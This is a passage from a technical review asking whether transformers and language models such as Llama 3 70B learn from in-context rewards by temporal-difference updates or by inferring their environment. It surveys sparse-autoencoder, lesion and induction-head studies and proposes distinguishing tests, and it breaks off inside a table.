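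Despite its name, S-ICQL provides no evidence of in-context TD. The TD errors train the transformer's weights during pretraining, and the policy output can select actions without using the value outputs. The design is closer to environment inference, since all the policy's information about the task, apart from the current state, comes through an encoder trained to predict rewards and transitions.

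The second system gives a transformer an explicit belief about rewards. *Heuristic Transformer* (Dippel, Peng and Lisitsa, 2026) uses a variational auto-encoder, a network that compresses data into a probability distribution over a few hidden variables. The network is trained to reconstruct the rewards of past transitions, so the distribution comes to represent the agent's belief about the reward function. According to a longer version of the paper (2025), this belief starts as a standard normal distribution, and the training objective keeps each new belief close to the previous one except where the observed rewards justify a change.

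A transformer then receives the belief, the original transitions and the query state, and learns to output the optimal action. The belief leaves out transition probabilities, so the policy is not fully Bayes-optimal even in theory. This is why the name includes "Heuristic".

Dippel and colleagues tested the system on four simulated movement tasks, a three-dimensional navigation task with images, Dark Room, and a larger version of Dark Room. It adapted faster and earned more reward than DPT in both Dark Room versions, and its advantage was greater in the larger one. It also did better than DPT when the environment sometimes changed the agent's actions at random.

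In the movement tasks, its average return was 3,565 on Walker2d, against 3,099 for DPT, and 1,968 on HalfCheetah, against 1,879. The Walker2d result is uncertain because both averages have an error of 433. Each movement task also has a fixed environment, so the agent has little to infer, and Dippel and colleagues found that more varied training data improved their system's results. These gains are therefore weak evidence that the belief itself helps. The Dark Room results are more relevant because the goal there is unknown to the agent.

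Even those results can't show what an ordinary transformer does. The auto-encoder computes its belief from the same transitions that DPT receives, so the belief contains no evidence about the current task that DPT lacks. The improvement suggests that DPT doesn't fully use its context. DPT might have no environment-inference stage, or one less accurate than a network trained specifically to predict rewards.

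## Do language models form temporal-difference errors when they learn from rewards in the prompt?

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for TD errors inside the language model Llama 3 70B. Llama had learned to predict text, but it could also improve at simple tasks from rewards in its prompt. In three tasks, some of its activations resembled TD errors, and its performance fell when the researchers removed them. This is good evidence that Llama keeps track of rewards and of what tends to follow each state, but much weaker evidence that it does so by TD learning.

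The paper appeared at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. A preprint with the same title (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) reports the same main numbers, but only for Llama. The published version adds two other language models, a harder grid task, a significance test and a simpler alternative to TD.

### Searching for an error signal

Llama has 80 layers, and after each one the residual stream holds 8,192 numbers for every token. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because networks tend to spread many quantities over the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the basic design, which turns an activation vector z into a vector of latents h and then rebuilds z from it:

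h = ReLU(zW₁ + b₁), ẑ = hW₂ + b₂

Training minimises the squared error between z and ẑ plus a penalty on the total activity of the latents. Because of the penalty, only a few latents are active at a time, and each one is more likely to stand for a single quantity. The autoencoder could otherwise copy its input without separating anything.

Demircan and colleagues used the same procedure in each task:

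1. Record Llama's residual stream after every layer, at the token just before each action or prediction.
2. Train a separate autoencoder on the recordings from each layer.
3. Run an ordinary learning algorithm on the same experience to get its values and TD errors at each step.
4. Correlate every latent with these quantities. The researchers call the latents that resemble TD errors "TD latents".
5. Lesion a TD latent by setting it to zero, put the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the original activation, and run Llama on.

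They also tried a stronger intervention with a factor of −10, which the preprint calls clamping and the published version calls scaling.

In the two tasks with rewards, the algorithm was Q-learning, which has the TD error

δ = r + γ maxₐ q(s′, a) − q(s, a)

with γ = 0.99. The researchers did not use the error of the latest transition alone. They averaged over the last four transitions in the first task and over the whole history in the others, since a transformer can attend to all of its past experience at once. This makes their learner resemble the batch updates of Theorem 1.

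The method itself has some limits. A latent that passes through a ReLU cannot be negative, so a single latent can track negative TD errors only by falling from a positive baseline. Standard autoencoders also treat each token separately, whereas a TD error depends on the history. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) argue in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that this separation often leads autoencoders to find concepts that are noisy or specific to particular tokens.

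### The two-step task

In each episode, Llama chose Left or Right and reached an apple or an orange, with no reward. It then chose Left or Right again and received some points, and the episode ended. The same choices always had the same results. Each of the 100 runs had 30 episodes. Choices in the first seven were random so that Llama had varied examples to learn from.

Llama earned clearly more than chance and often found the best path. The version with 8 billion parameters stayed roughly at chance level.

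The researchers fitted several simple learners to Llama's choices and compared their negative log-likelihoods. This is the sum of −log p over all choices, where p is the probability the fitted learner gave to Llama's actual choice, so a lower score means a better fit. Q-learning scored 2,729, while a myopic version with γ = 0, which uses only immediate rewards, scored 2,864.

The first choice never brings an immediate reward, so the myopic learner does not learn to prefer either side. It learns the second choice just as Q-learning does. The gap between the scores therefore measures how much Llama's first choices depended on later points. The gap is statistically reliable (paired t-test across runs, t(99) = −3.40, p = 0.001).

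But the gap is small. If the scores cover the 4,600 choices that Llama made itself, Q-learning gave those choices a typical probability of about 55%, compared with 54% for the myopic learner and 50% for a coin toss. This is partly because Llama's choices were drawn at random from its predicted probabilities. Still, Q-learning leaves most of Llama's behaviour in this task unexplained, even though it was the best of the learners tested.

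Some of the models compared with Q-learning were also weak. A repetition model, which favours actions that Llama has often chosen before in the same state, scored 5,745, worse than chance. If the strength of repetition had been adjustable, a strength of zero would have matched chance, so this result provides little evidence about repetition in general. For the published version, a reviewer suggested a look-up model that favours the actions from the best episode so far, but Q-learning fitted better than that model too. Neither comparison rules out an agent that has worked out the rules of the game, because in such a predictable task that agent would mostly make the same choices as a Q-learner.

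### The TD latent in layer 34

The latent that best matched the TD error was in layer 34, with a correlation of 0.58, so it accounted for about a third of the variance. The recordings also covered versions of the task in which the rewards or transitions changed halfway through. The latent jumped at many of the same surprising events as the TD error.

Luck is not a plausible explanation for the correlation, even though it was chosen as the best of many. Each layer has at most a few dozen latents that vary, or about 2,000 across all layers. If these were unrelated to the task, the best correlation among them would typically be only about 0.05 over 6,000 choices.

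The more serious problem is that almost any latent will be related to the task. The autoencoders were specific to this game, in which little varies besides the state, the choices and the points. The TD error depends on these same quantities, so a latent for recent points or surprising events could correlate with it without taking part in a TD update. The researchers also chose to average over four transitions partly because this fitted Llama's activations well, which makes the correlation look somewhat stronger than it would in an independent test.

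Half of the steps can't distinguish TD learning from simple reward prediction. No state follows the second choice, so the error is r − q(s, a) for both Q-learning and the myopic learner. Only the first choice tests whether the signal includes the value of the next state.

Lesioning the latent gave more direct evidence, because Llama then earned significantly fewer points and behaved less like a Q-learner. Llama did not behave less like a Q-learner when the researchers instead lesioned the latent that had the lowest correlation with the TD error in the same layer. With the factor of −10, later layers contained weaker correlates of both Q-values and TD errors.

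The control lesion shows that the reconstruction alone did not cause the damage. But the control latent has almost no correlation with the TD error, so it may carry little information about the game. A better control would be an equally active latent that follows the points or the state. The intervention with a factor of −10 is also hard to interpret because it pushes the activations far outside their normal range.

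If the latent carries a TD error, raising it after a choice should make Llama more likely to repeat that choice in the same state, and lowering it should make Llama less likely to do so. The reported results are for overall performance and fit, which would also suffer if the latent carried some other information about rewards.

The two models added in the published version, Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, make the correlations harder to interpret. Neither learned the two-step task as well as Llama, and the simple learners fitted their choices less well. Yet their latents correlated with values and TD errors about as strongly as Llama's did. Such latents may therefore be common in models that read about rewards, even those that don't learn to choose well. The researchers show no lesion results for either model.

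### Predicting a learner in a grid

For the second task, Demircan and colleagues trained 50 Q-learning agents to walk from a fixed start to a fixed goal on a 5 × 5 grid. An agent lost a point for each step and gained one for entering the goal. Llama received the agent's coordinates, actions and rewards as text and had to predict the agent's next action rather than choose actions itself.

Llama's predictions improved as it read more. They got worse when the actions stayed the same but the rewards were +1 or −1 drawn at random. Removing the rewards from the prompt made no difference while the agent was exploring, but it made later predictions slightly worse.

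Another control reversed the sign of every reward, so that reaching the goal lost a point and every other step earned one. This harmed Llama's predictions less than removing the rewards did. Literal Q-learning should have produced the opposite result, because a learner trained on the reversed rewards would prefer to avoid the goal, and its preferences would predict the agent's actions poorly. The result suggests that Llama partly used the rewards as markers of where an episode ended, regardless of their sign, which is difficult to reconcile with literal Q-learning.

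The correlations were higher than in the two-step task. Most layers had latents that matched the agent's Q-values and TD errors better than those of a myopic learner or an agent trained on the random rewards. The researchers lesioned four latents in four layers, all from layer 40 onwards, that each had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the TD error. Llama then predicted actions much less accurately, while lesioning uncorrelated latents in the same layers had very little effect.

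But finding such signals is less surprising here, because the text describes the behaviour of a Q-learner. Llama could represent the agent's expectations in order to predict what the agent will do, much as a model pretrained by algorithm distillation may contain the algorithm it copies. An error averaged over the whole history also changes slowly and tends to shrink as the agent improves, so a latent that only tracked the agent's progress could correlate with that error. The agent trained on random rewards partly controls for this, but its errors may not follow the same trend.

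The published version adds a 7 × 7 grid in which every episode starts from a random square. The look-up model had predicted the agent's actions about as well as Llama did on the original grid, but it stayed near chance on the larger one, where Llama still learned to predict the actions. Llama also predicted well on squares that the agent had previously crossed only on paths from other starting points. Demircan and colleagues conclude that Llama "is indeed doing TD learning."

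This claim is stronger than the comparison supports. A model that had inferred the goal's coordinates could also predict steps towards it from a new starting square. A still simpler strategy is to copy the action that followed an earlier visit to the same square. Once the agent stops exploring, its last action on a square predicts its next one well. Neither strategy requires TD, and the look-up model represents neither of them. The reward controls show that Llama used more than the sequence of actions, although removing the rewards changed its accuracy by only a few percentage points.

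### Learning a graph without rewards

TD can also learn which states follow which, without any rewards. The usual target is the successor representation M, the table of expected discounted visits from earlier:

M(s, s′) = E[Σₜ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s]

The sum starts at t = 0, so it counts the present moment as a visit. The TD error for a transition from s to s′ is a vector with one entry for every state:

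δ = 1ₛ + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·)

Here 1ₛ is a vector with a 1 for the current state and zeros elsewhere, and it replaces the reward. If a learner knows M, it can find the value of any state by multiplying the expected visits to each state by the reward there and adding up the results.

The third task was a random walk on a graph of 15 words, divided into three communities of five. Every word had four neighbours, and two words in each community linked it to the other communities. Llama read a sequence such as "cake, horse, gift, horse" and predicted the next word. Since the walk chose among four neighbours at random, no method could average more than 25% accuracy. Llama's accuracy was close to this limit after about 100 steps and averaged 24.3% overall.

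The model also seemed to learn more than the task required. When the researchers plotted its activations for the 15 words on a plane, the three communities became clearer from layer to layer. From about layer 20, a linear decoder could tell whether a word linked two communities, although predicting the next word doesn't require this information.

A model could learn this structure by counting transitions, so Demircan and colleagues compared a learner that learned M by TD with one that counted how often each word followed another, which gives a transition matrix P. For each state, they found the latent that correlated best with the learner's estimates, then averaged these correlations over states and runs.

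| Learner | Correlation with its estimates | Correlation with its error signal |
|---|---|---|
| Successor representation, learned by TD | 0.62 | 0.60 (TD error) |
| Transition matrix, learned by counting | 0.49 | 0.18 (surprise at the next word) |

The researchers found the same ordering with another measure, which compares whole sets of activations instead of single latents.

### Why a successor representation need not come from TD

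The first difficulty is mathematical. The successor representation follows directly from the transition matrix:

M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹

In the earlier A–B example, with γ = 0.5, the series gives the same two entries as before, 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 and 1/2 + 1/8 + … = 2/3. For a known γ, we can also reverse the formula to get P from M, so the two tables contain the same information. A model that counted transitions could compute M from the counts without forming a TD error. The better match to M is therefore evidence about how Llama represents the graph, but it can't show how Llama learned it.

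The comparison may also favour M because M counts the present visit, which gives every state a large entry for itself. P has zeros in those places because the walk never stays on the same word. A latent that encodes only the present word will therefore match M much better than it matches P.

This effect can be calculated. For a word inside one of the communities, with γ = 0.99 and both tables fully learned, the correlations are as follows:

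| When the latent is active | Correlation with M | Correlation with P |
|---|---|---|
| When the word is the present one | 0.59 | −0.16 |
| When the word is the present or the previous one | 0.65 | 0.21 |

The tables in the experiment were still being learned, so their correlations would differ somewhat. But latents that carry no information about the graph beyond the last two words could still match M about as well as the researchers found. They would not explain the correlation of 0.49 with P, which requires Llama to have latents that respond to a word's neighbours. Any model that predicts the next word must have such latents.

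The comparison of the error signals has a similar weakness. If M starts at zero, the first TD errors equal 1ₛ, which identifies the current word. Surprise at the next word contains no such term. The difference between 0.60 and 0.18 may therefore partly reflect how easily a latent can encode the current word.

The lesion evidence is mixed. Setting the best TD latent in layer 64 to zero lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. Each neighbour is equally likely, so the share of its predictions that were valid neighbours fell from about 97% to about 76%. The communities were also less distinct in the next layer, and later latents matched M less well.

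Correlations with the TD error, however, recovered quickly in the layers after the lesion. Later layers may recompute the error from the context, or the model may hold several copies of it. But if the error drives the learning of M, it is puzzling that the match to M stayed weaker after these correlations had recovered. Demircan and colleagues report no control lesion for this task, so part of the fall in accuracy may come from the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction.

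The paper does not identify the circuit behind these signals, meaning the attention heads and other components that compute them. It also leaves open whether induction heads could produce such representations. Later work on similar graph tasks suggests that induction heads may explain a good deal of them.

### Graph-shaped activations from copying

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave language models random walks over words arranged in a grid or ring. They compared the task to in-context reinforcement learning, where a model has to understand an environment and its dynamics from the exploration it is shown. As the walk got longer, the model's activations for the words took on the shape of the grid or ring. They interpreted this as the model reorganising its representations and then using them to predict the next word.

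*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. An induction circuit copies from earlier in the text. If "bird" followed "apple" before, the circuit predicts "bird" when "apple" appears again. It needs two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads add information about each word to the position after it. Induction heads then attend to positions that follow earlier occurrences of the current word. On a random walk, every word that has followed "apple" is one of its neighbours, so copying always gives a valid answer.

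Arditi tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with a 4 × 4 grid of words. Intact, the model gave valid neighbours a total probability of about 0.90 after 1,000 words. Switching off different attention heads had these effects:

| Heads switched off | Probability given to valid neighbours |
|---|---|
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
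| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

Without the 32 induction heads, the activations still formed a grid, but the model did much worse at the task, so the grid alone is not enough for good predictions. The grid disappeared when Arditi switched off the previous-token heads.

This may be because these heads mix each word with the one before it, which is always a neighbour on a random walk. Arditi gave 16 words random vectors, then added the average of its neighbours' vectors to each word's vector. After this single step, plotting the vectors along their two main directions of variation showed a clear grid.

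In matrix form, the step multiplies the vectors by I + P, the first two terms of the series for the successor representation with γ set to 1. Mixing words with their neighbours therefore produces something like a successor representation without any learning rule, and mixing again in later layers would add higher powers of P. This is probably the simplest explanation for the maps that Demircan and colleagues found, although nobody appears to have switched off these heads in Llama 3 70B on their graph.

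The explanation does not account for why the grid becomes visible only after many words, since previous-token heads work from the start of the text. Real heads also transform the information they move, whereas Arditi's simple model adds it unchanged. The explanation concerns graphs, where copying is enough, but in the two-step task, copying what came next earlier in the text would repeat bad choices as well as good ones. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 stayed at chance on this task, while a model of the same size from the next release learned the grid of words well. Learning from rewards therefore seems to need more than the ability to follow a graph.

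### Evidence for a belief about the graph

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that something closer to environment inference plays a role. They also used Llama-3.1-8B, but mixed walks on a 4 × 4 grid with walks on a 16-word ring. When both graphs used the same words in equal proportions, plots of the activations showed both shapes, along different directions. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying would have produced a single blend of the two.

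This evidence isn't conclusive. The directions in such plots are at right angles by construction, and a blend of two graphs can show a different pattern along each direction. The numbers are also less supportive than the plots. Kowalyshyn and colleagues measured how far apart neighbouring words were in the activations, where a lower score means a better match to the graph. For the ring, the score rose from 0.785 in a short context to 0.828 in a long one, although it should have fallen.

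Their interventions are more informative. In one experiment, they took the activation at the last word of a walk on one graph and inserted it into a walk on the other graph that ended on the same word. In late layers, this transferred almost all of the model's preference for the word's neighbours in the first graph. It even raised the scores of neighbours that had never followed the word in the second walk. But the inserted activation came from a walk on the first graph, where the model could have seen those neighbours and copied them. A late activation may also contain little more than a finished prediction.

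In another experiment, they averaged the activations over many walks on each graph and took the difference between the averages. Adding five times this difference to new walks on the ring moved the model's preferences about 45% of the way towards the grid. Reversing its sign reversed the effect, and random directions of the same size did almost nothing. This direction therefore influences which graph the model's predictions follow, though it had much less effect on predictions about particular links that were missing from the walk.

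Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and a representation of the graph work together. That is plausible, but the direction might instead encode a list of likely next words rather than the graph as a whole. Either way, these experiments involve no rewards, and nothing in them requires a TD error.

### Value signals during reasoning

Other research has found signals for values and errors in language models when no rewards appear in the prompt. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) studied models as they solved problems, mainly in mathematics. Here the state is the text written so far, and its value is the probability that the model will reach the correct answer.

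They trained a small network to predict this value from a model's activations, then removed the inputs with the smallest weights. The network kept most of its accuracy with fewer than 1% of its inputs, which they call "value neurons". A neuron here is one of the numbers in the residual stream, not an SAE latent. Predictions made before the model has written anything are only modestly accurate. Across four models and two sets of problems, a correct attempt had a higher predicted value than an incorrect one about 67% of the time, compared with 62% when comparing only the lengths of the questions.

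Setting the top 1% of value neurons to zero in a single layer reduced a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers tested one at a time. Removing the same number of random neurons left accuracy at 74.6%. In a test on one of these layers, performance on other reasoning tasks also fell, while recall of facts changed little.

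Xu and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that the model uses its value estimates. Some of the value neurons may simply have unusually large activations, and removing those could disrupt the model's reasoning whatever they represent. The comparison with recalled facts doesn't rule this out, because an early disturbance has many more chances to cause a mistake in a long calculation than in recalling a fact.

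Xu and colleagues also looked for TD errors. They split each solution into paragraphs and had the model complete it several times from the end of each one. The share of correct completions gave an estimate of the value at that point, V. Their TD error for paragraph t is

δₜ = γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁)

The error is positive when a paragraph makes success more likely and negative when it makes success less likely. A small set of neurons could again predict this error. Xu and colleagues call them "dopamine neurons", after the brain cells that signal errors in predicted reward. One neuron's activity peaked when the model found a crucial step and dipped when the model made a mistake. Xu and colleagues trained and tested the predictor only on paragraphs where the error's absolute value was above 0.3, so it may be less accurate for ordinary steps.

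The researchers used their predictor to choose among four versions of each paragraph that a model wrote. Keeping the version with the highest predicted error gave an average accuracy of 72.3% over three models, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random. The activations therefore contain information about whether a step helped, but this result doesn't show that the models use it, because the predictor made the choice.

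These signals differ from in-context TD because the model receives no reward while it writes, and there is no sign that it uses the error to revise its value estimate for an earlier state. A model that made a new judgement after each paragraph about whether it was likely to succeed would produce the same changes in value. The Qwen models had also received reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which may have strengthened such judgements. The results make it more plausible that a language model can represent a value and a change in value, which in-context TD would require, but there is still no evidence that it updates earlier values.

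## Which observations could tell the two accounts apart?

In-context TD and environment inference make different predictions mainly when the record is short, the transformer has few layers, or knowledge from pretraining matters. Most observations of a transformer's choices can't distinguish them, partly because TD, repeated often enough, reaches the same values as a method that first estimates the environment. Psychologists have tests that separate TD from planning, but those tests are meant for learners that process each experience once. In-context TD reprocesses the whole record in every layer, so on several of these tests it gives the result expected of planning.

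### The values that TD converges to

Suppose a record contains eight short episodes with two states, X and Y:

- One episode starts in X, moves to Y without a reward, and then ends without a reward.
- Six episodes start in Y and end immediately with a reward of 1.
- One episode starts in Y and ends immediately without a reward.

Six of the eight visits to Y led to a reward, so v(Y) should be 3/4 (with γ = 1, which is fine because every episode ends). The value of X is less obvious. The only episode that passed through X ended without a reward, which suggests a value of 0, but X led to Y, which suggests a value of 3/4.

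Monte Carlo methods average the total reward that followed each visit to a state, so they give X a value of 0, which fits the record perfectly. TD gives 3/4. If the process is Markov, meaning that what happens after Y doesn't depend on how the agent got there, 3/4 is the better prediction for new episodes. TD uses all eight visits to Y as evidence about X, while Monte Carlo uses only one.

The TD answer is an instance of a general result. Suppose a learner goes through a fixed record repeatedly and changes its values only after each complete pass. If the state features are linearly independent and the step size is small enough, TD(0) converges to a single set of values for the states in the record, regardless of the starting weights. These are the exact values of the maximum-likelihood model, the model that makes the record most probable:

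v = (I − γP̂)⁻¹r̂

As before, P̂ contains the fraction of times each state followed another, and r̂ contains the average reward after each state. Researchers call v the certainty-equivalence estimate because it is computed as if the estimated model were certainly correct.

Each layer of the transformer that Wang, Blaser and colleagues constructed makes one such pass. A layer updates the value of X by combining the recorded transitions out of X with the current values of the states they led to. Using P̂ would give the same result, so the record in the context works as an implicit model.

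This implicit model mixes the environment with the policy that produced the record. Suppose a policy chooses left or right with equal probability, and left gives a reward of 1 while right gives 0. The value of the state is 0.5, but if the record contains three lefts and one right, TD converges to 0.75. *Reducing Sampling Error in Batch Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) corrects this with PSEC-TD(0), which weights each action by its probability under the policy divided by its frequency in the record. In the example, each left is weighted by 0.5/0.75 and the right by 0.5/0.25, which brings the estimate back to 0.5. On three value-estimation tasks, PSEC-TD(0) had a lower mean squared error than TD(0).

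An agent that had inferred what each action does could evaluate any policy from the same record by changing the action probabilities. The transformer in Theorem 1 can't do this because its input contains no actions. A researcher could test a model by asking it to evaluate a policy other than the one that produced the record. Success would rule out plain TD(0) on state values, but not methods like Q-learning that estimate values for one policy while following another.

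### Values and linear models

With fewer features than states, TD usually can't match the values of the maximum-likelihood model. A weaker equivalence still holds. Parr, Li and colleagues (2008), in *An Analysis of Linear Models, Linear Value-Function Approximation, and Feature Selection*, compare linear TD with a method that fits a linear model. The model consists of a matrix F that predicts the next state's features from the present ones, and a vector g that predicts the reward. If least squares determines both, the exact value function of this model has the weights

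w = (I − γF)⁻¹g

Substituting the least-squares formulas for F and g gives the same w that linear TD converges to. The equivalence also holds for Q-values under a fixed policy, with features that describe state–action pairs. So an agent that alternates between estimating Q-values this way and improving its policy solves a linear model in each round.

It might seem to follow that every TD learner infers its environment. But F and g can be badly wrong even when the values are exactly right. Parr and colleagues give the extreme case of a learner whose only feature is the true value function. The earlier two-state example makes this concrete. State A leads to B without a reward, B leads back to A with a reward of 1, γ is 0.5, and the true values are 2/3 and 4/3. Let the single feature be 1 in A and 2 in B. Least squares then gives F = 0.8 and g = 0.4, so w = 0.4 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 2/3. This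 yields the correct values, but the model makes poor predictions:

| | Predicted reward | Real reward | Predicted next feature | Real next feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Leaving B | 0.8 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |

The errors in the rewards and in the next features cancel exactly. An activation that held F and g would not encode this environment, so the equivalence doesn't provide an environment-inference stage as defined earlier.

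### When knowledge from pretraining matters

Bayesian inference uses a prior as well as the record, while certainty equivalence uses only the record. In the X–Y example, Y is rewarded on six of eight visits, so certainty equivalence estimates its reward probability as 0.75. If every reward probability for Y is equally likely beforehand, the Bayesian posterior average is (6 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.7. With 600 rewards in 800 visits, the posterior average is 0.749, almost the same as the certainty-equivalence estimate. Researchers should therefore look for the influence of a prior in short contexts.

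A prior that links different parts of the environment has a much larger effect. Suppose that every corridor in pretraining had a reward of 1 at exactly one end, and that the context contains a single visit to the left end, which was empty. An agent that infers the environment should assign a value of 1 to a step right from square 4, while in-context TD with one-hot features and starting values of zero should assign it 0.

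A TD agent with higher starting values could also go right, so a better test compares the value of stepping right from square 4 in two contexts, one where the left end was empty and one where it gave a reward of 1. Environment inference should give a value of 1 in the first context and 0 in the second. TD with a separate entry for each state–action pair should give the same value in both, whatever its starting values, because neither context contains a step right from square 4.

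The construction in Theorem 1 also predicts, more generally, that the value estimate is linear in the rewards. Doubling every reward in the context doubles the estimate, and a context without rewards gives an estimate of exactly zero. This holds for any state features and any choice of the matrix C, because the attention scores depend only on the state features and the rewards enter only through the bottom row. An agent with the corridor prior breaks this rule, since after seeing an empty left end it should expect a reward of 1 on the right, even though the context contains no rewards. However, observing linearity would not rule out every form of environment inference, because the certainty-equivalence estimate is also linear in the rewards.

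The main weakness of these tests is that a trained transformer may not use one-hot features. Its early layers could turn the input into features that already encode the prior. Suppose they give the step onto the left end a feature of 1 and the step onto the right end a feature of −1, and subtract 0.5 from every observed reward. If the left end is empty, its adjusted reward is −0.5, and TD learns the weight w = −0.5. Adding the 0.5 back gives the right end a value of (−0.5) × (−1) + 0.5 = 1, the same as under environment inference. If the left end has a reward of 1, TD learns w = 0.5 and the right end gets a value of 0.

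In this case the two accounts describe the same computation. The sign of w encodes the position of the goal, and reversing the sign would make the agent turn round. An activation that held w would be an environment-inference stage that TD had computed. The corridor test therefore gives clear results only when the experimenter controls the state features, as in the linear transformers of Wang, Blaser and colleagues, not in a language model.

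### Distant rewards and rarely visited states

The number of layers offers another test for TD, because it limits how far away a reward can be and still affect the estimate. In a four-layer transformer that runs TD with γ = 0.9, one-hot features and updates that correct for how often each state occurs, a reward of 1 four steps away adds 0.729 to the estimate. The same reward five steps away adds 0, although its correct discounted value is 0.656. An experimenter could lengthen a corridor one square at a time and look for this sudden drop.

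A drop would be good evidence that the network passes values backwards one step per layer. It would not show that the network had failed to infer its environment, because planning in an inferred environment can have the same limit, as in the construction for UCB-VI. An agent avoids the limit if it can choose an action directly from the inferred environment, for instance by comparing its coordinates with the goal's.

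Rarely visited states provide another test, because the fixed matrix C in Theorem 1 makes their values change slowly. In the X–Y example, eight of the nine transitions start in Y and one starts in X. If C is 9/8 times the identity matrix, the first layer gives Y its correct value of 0.75, but each later layer removes only an eighth of the remaining error for X. After 15 layers, X has a value of about 0.63.

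Now suppose the record contains ten times as many visits to Y, with the same share of rewards, and still only one visit to X. The extra data improves the evidence about Y and therefore about X. But the single transition out of X now counts for much less in the average, and after 15 layers X has a value of only about 0.13. An agent that estimates the environment would have no reason to lower the value of X. If a trained model showed this drop, it would be hard to explain except as a TD update with a fixed step size. Not finding the drop would be weaker evidence against in-context TD, because the softmax version avoids it.

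### Changed rewards and the order of events

Researchers who study animals and people distinguish model-free learning, which adjusts the values of actions through prediction errors, from model-based learning, which plans with a model that predicts the outcomes of actions. Outcome devaluation is the traditional way to tell them apart (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015, *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*). An animal learns to press two levers, each for a different flavour of food. Experimenters then make one flavour unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness somewhere else, and let the animal press the levers again without delivering any food. A model-based animal avoids the lever that produced that flavour. A model-free animal has no reason to avoid it, because it has not experienced a worse result from pressing it.

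The hall with two buttons allows a similar test for a transformer. Suppose red leads to room B, where the only exit gives a reward of 3, and blue leads to room C, where the only exit gives a reward of 2. The record begins with two episodes that use red, then two that use blue. Four more episodes start directly in room B, where the exit now gives no reward.

With all values starting at zero, γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.5, a learner that processes each transition once has q(hall, red) = 0.675 and q(hall, blue) = 0.45 after the first four episodes. The last four episodes reduce the value of room B to about 0.14 but don't change the value of the red button, so the learner still presses red. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) describes this slow adaptation as a typical weakness of model-free learning.

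In-context TD adapts immediately because it applies its updates to the whole record at once. The average reward in room B is now (3 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 6 = 1. The recorded steps from the hall to room B are still in the context, so the next layer sets q(hall, red) to 0.9. Blue has a higher value, 1.8, so the agent presses blue. A transformer that passed this devaluation test could be using either in-context TD or environment inference.

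A finer test would measure how quickly the preference changes. After one unrewarded exit, the average for room B is 2, so red and blue are equally good under in-context TD. If pretraining included rooms whose rewards stopped permanently, an agent that infers its environment should conclude that room B has probably stopped giving rewards and immediately prefer blue. The same reasoning applies when a button begins to lead somewhere else. TD averages old and new transitions in proportion to their number, whereas an agent that recognises a change can discard the old ones.

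Changing the order of the transitions distinguishes one-pass learning from both main accounts. Suppose a one-pass learner with a step size of 0.5 and γ = 0.9 sees the corridor steps from 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5, where the second brings a reward of 1. If it sees them in this order, it finishes with v(3) = 0. If it sees them in reverse, it has already raised v(4) to 0.5 when it processes the step from 3 to 4, so v(3) becomes 0.225. In-context TD(0) gives the same values in both orders, and so does Bayesian inference if the environment stays fixed.

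Order can matter in more elaborate versions of each account, such as TD(λ) or inference by an agent that expects its environment to change. The order effects that Chen and colleagues found in bandit models are therefore evidence against only the simplest versions.

### The two-step task

Devaluation usually gives one measurement per animal. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a two-step task that tests for planning on every trial. A person chooses between two options, each of which leads to one of two second-stage states, A or B. One option leads to A 70% of the time, and the other leads to B 70% of the time. There, the person chooses again and may win money. The transition probabilities stay fixed, but the chances of winning drift slowly, so the person has to keep learning.

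Rare transitions distinguish the two kinds of learner. Suppose red leads to room B with probability 0.7 and room C with probability 0.3, and blue does the reverse. A person presses red, ends up in room C, and wins. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to press red again, because pressing red was rewarded. A model-based learner becomes less likely to press red, because room C now seems more valuable and blue leads there more often. If the value of room C rises by 0.2, the expected value of red rises by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, while that of blue rises by 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.

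The model-free learner therefore tends to repeat any rewarded choice, whereas a reward after a rare transition makes the model-based learner more likely to switch. Daw and colleagues tested 17 people on about 200 trials each and found both patterns. Rewards made people more likely to repeat their choice overall (p < 10⁻⁸), and this effect depended on whether the transition was common or rare (p < 5 × 10⁻⁵). In a model that combined the two strategies, the median weights were 61% for model-free values and 39% for model-based values.

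In-context TD belongs with the model-based learner in this test, although it is a form of TD. Suppose each room has one exit that pays 1 or 0. The record contains ten presses of each button with the usual proportions of transitions, and half of the ten visits to each room were rewarded. All values are 0.5, ignoring discounting. One more trial goes from red to room C and brings a reward. The values then change as follows:

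| | Before | One-pass model-free learner | In-context TD after convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room C | 0.5 | higher | 6/11 ≈ 0.545 |
| Red | 0.5 | higher | 0.517 |
| Blue | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.532 |

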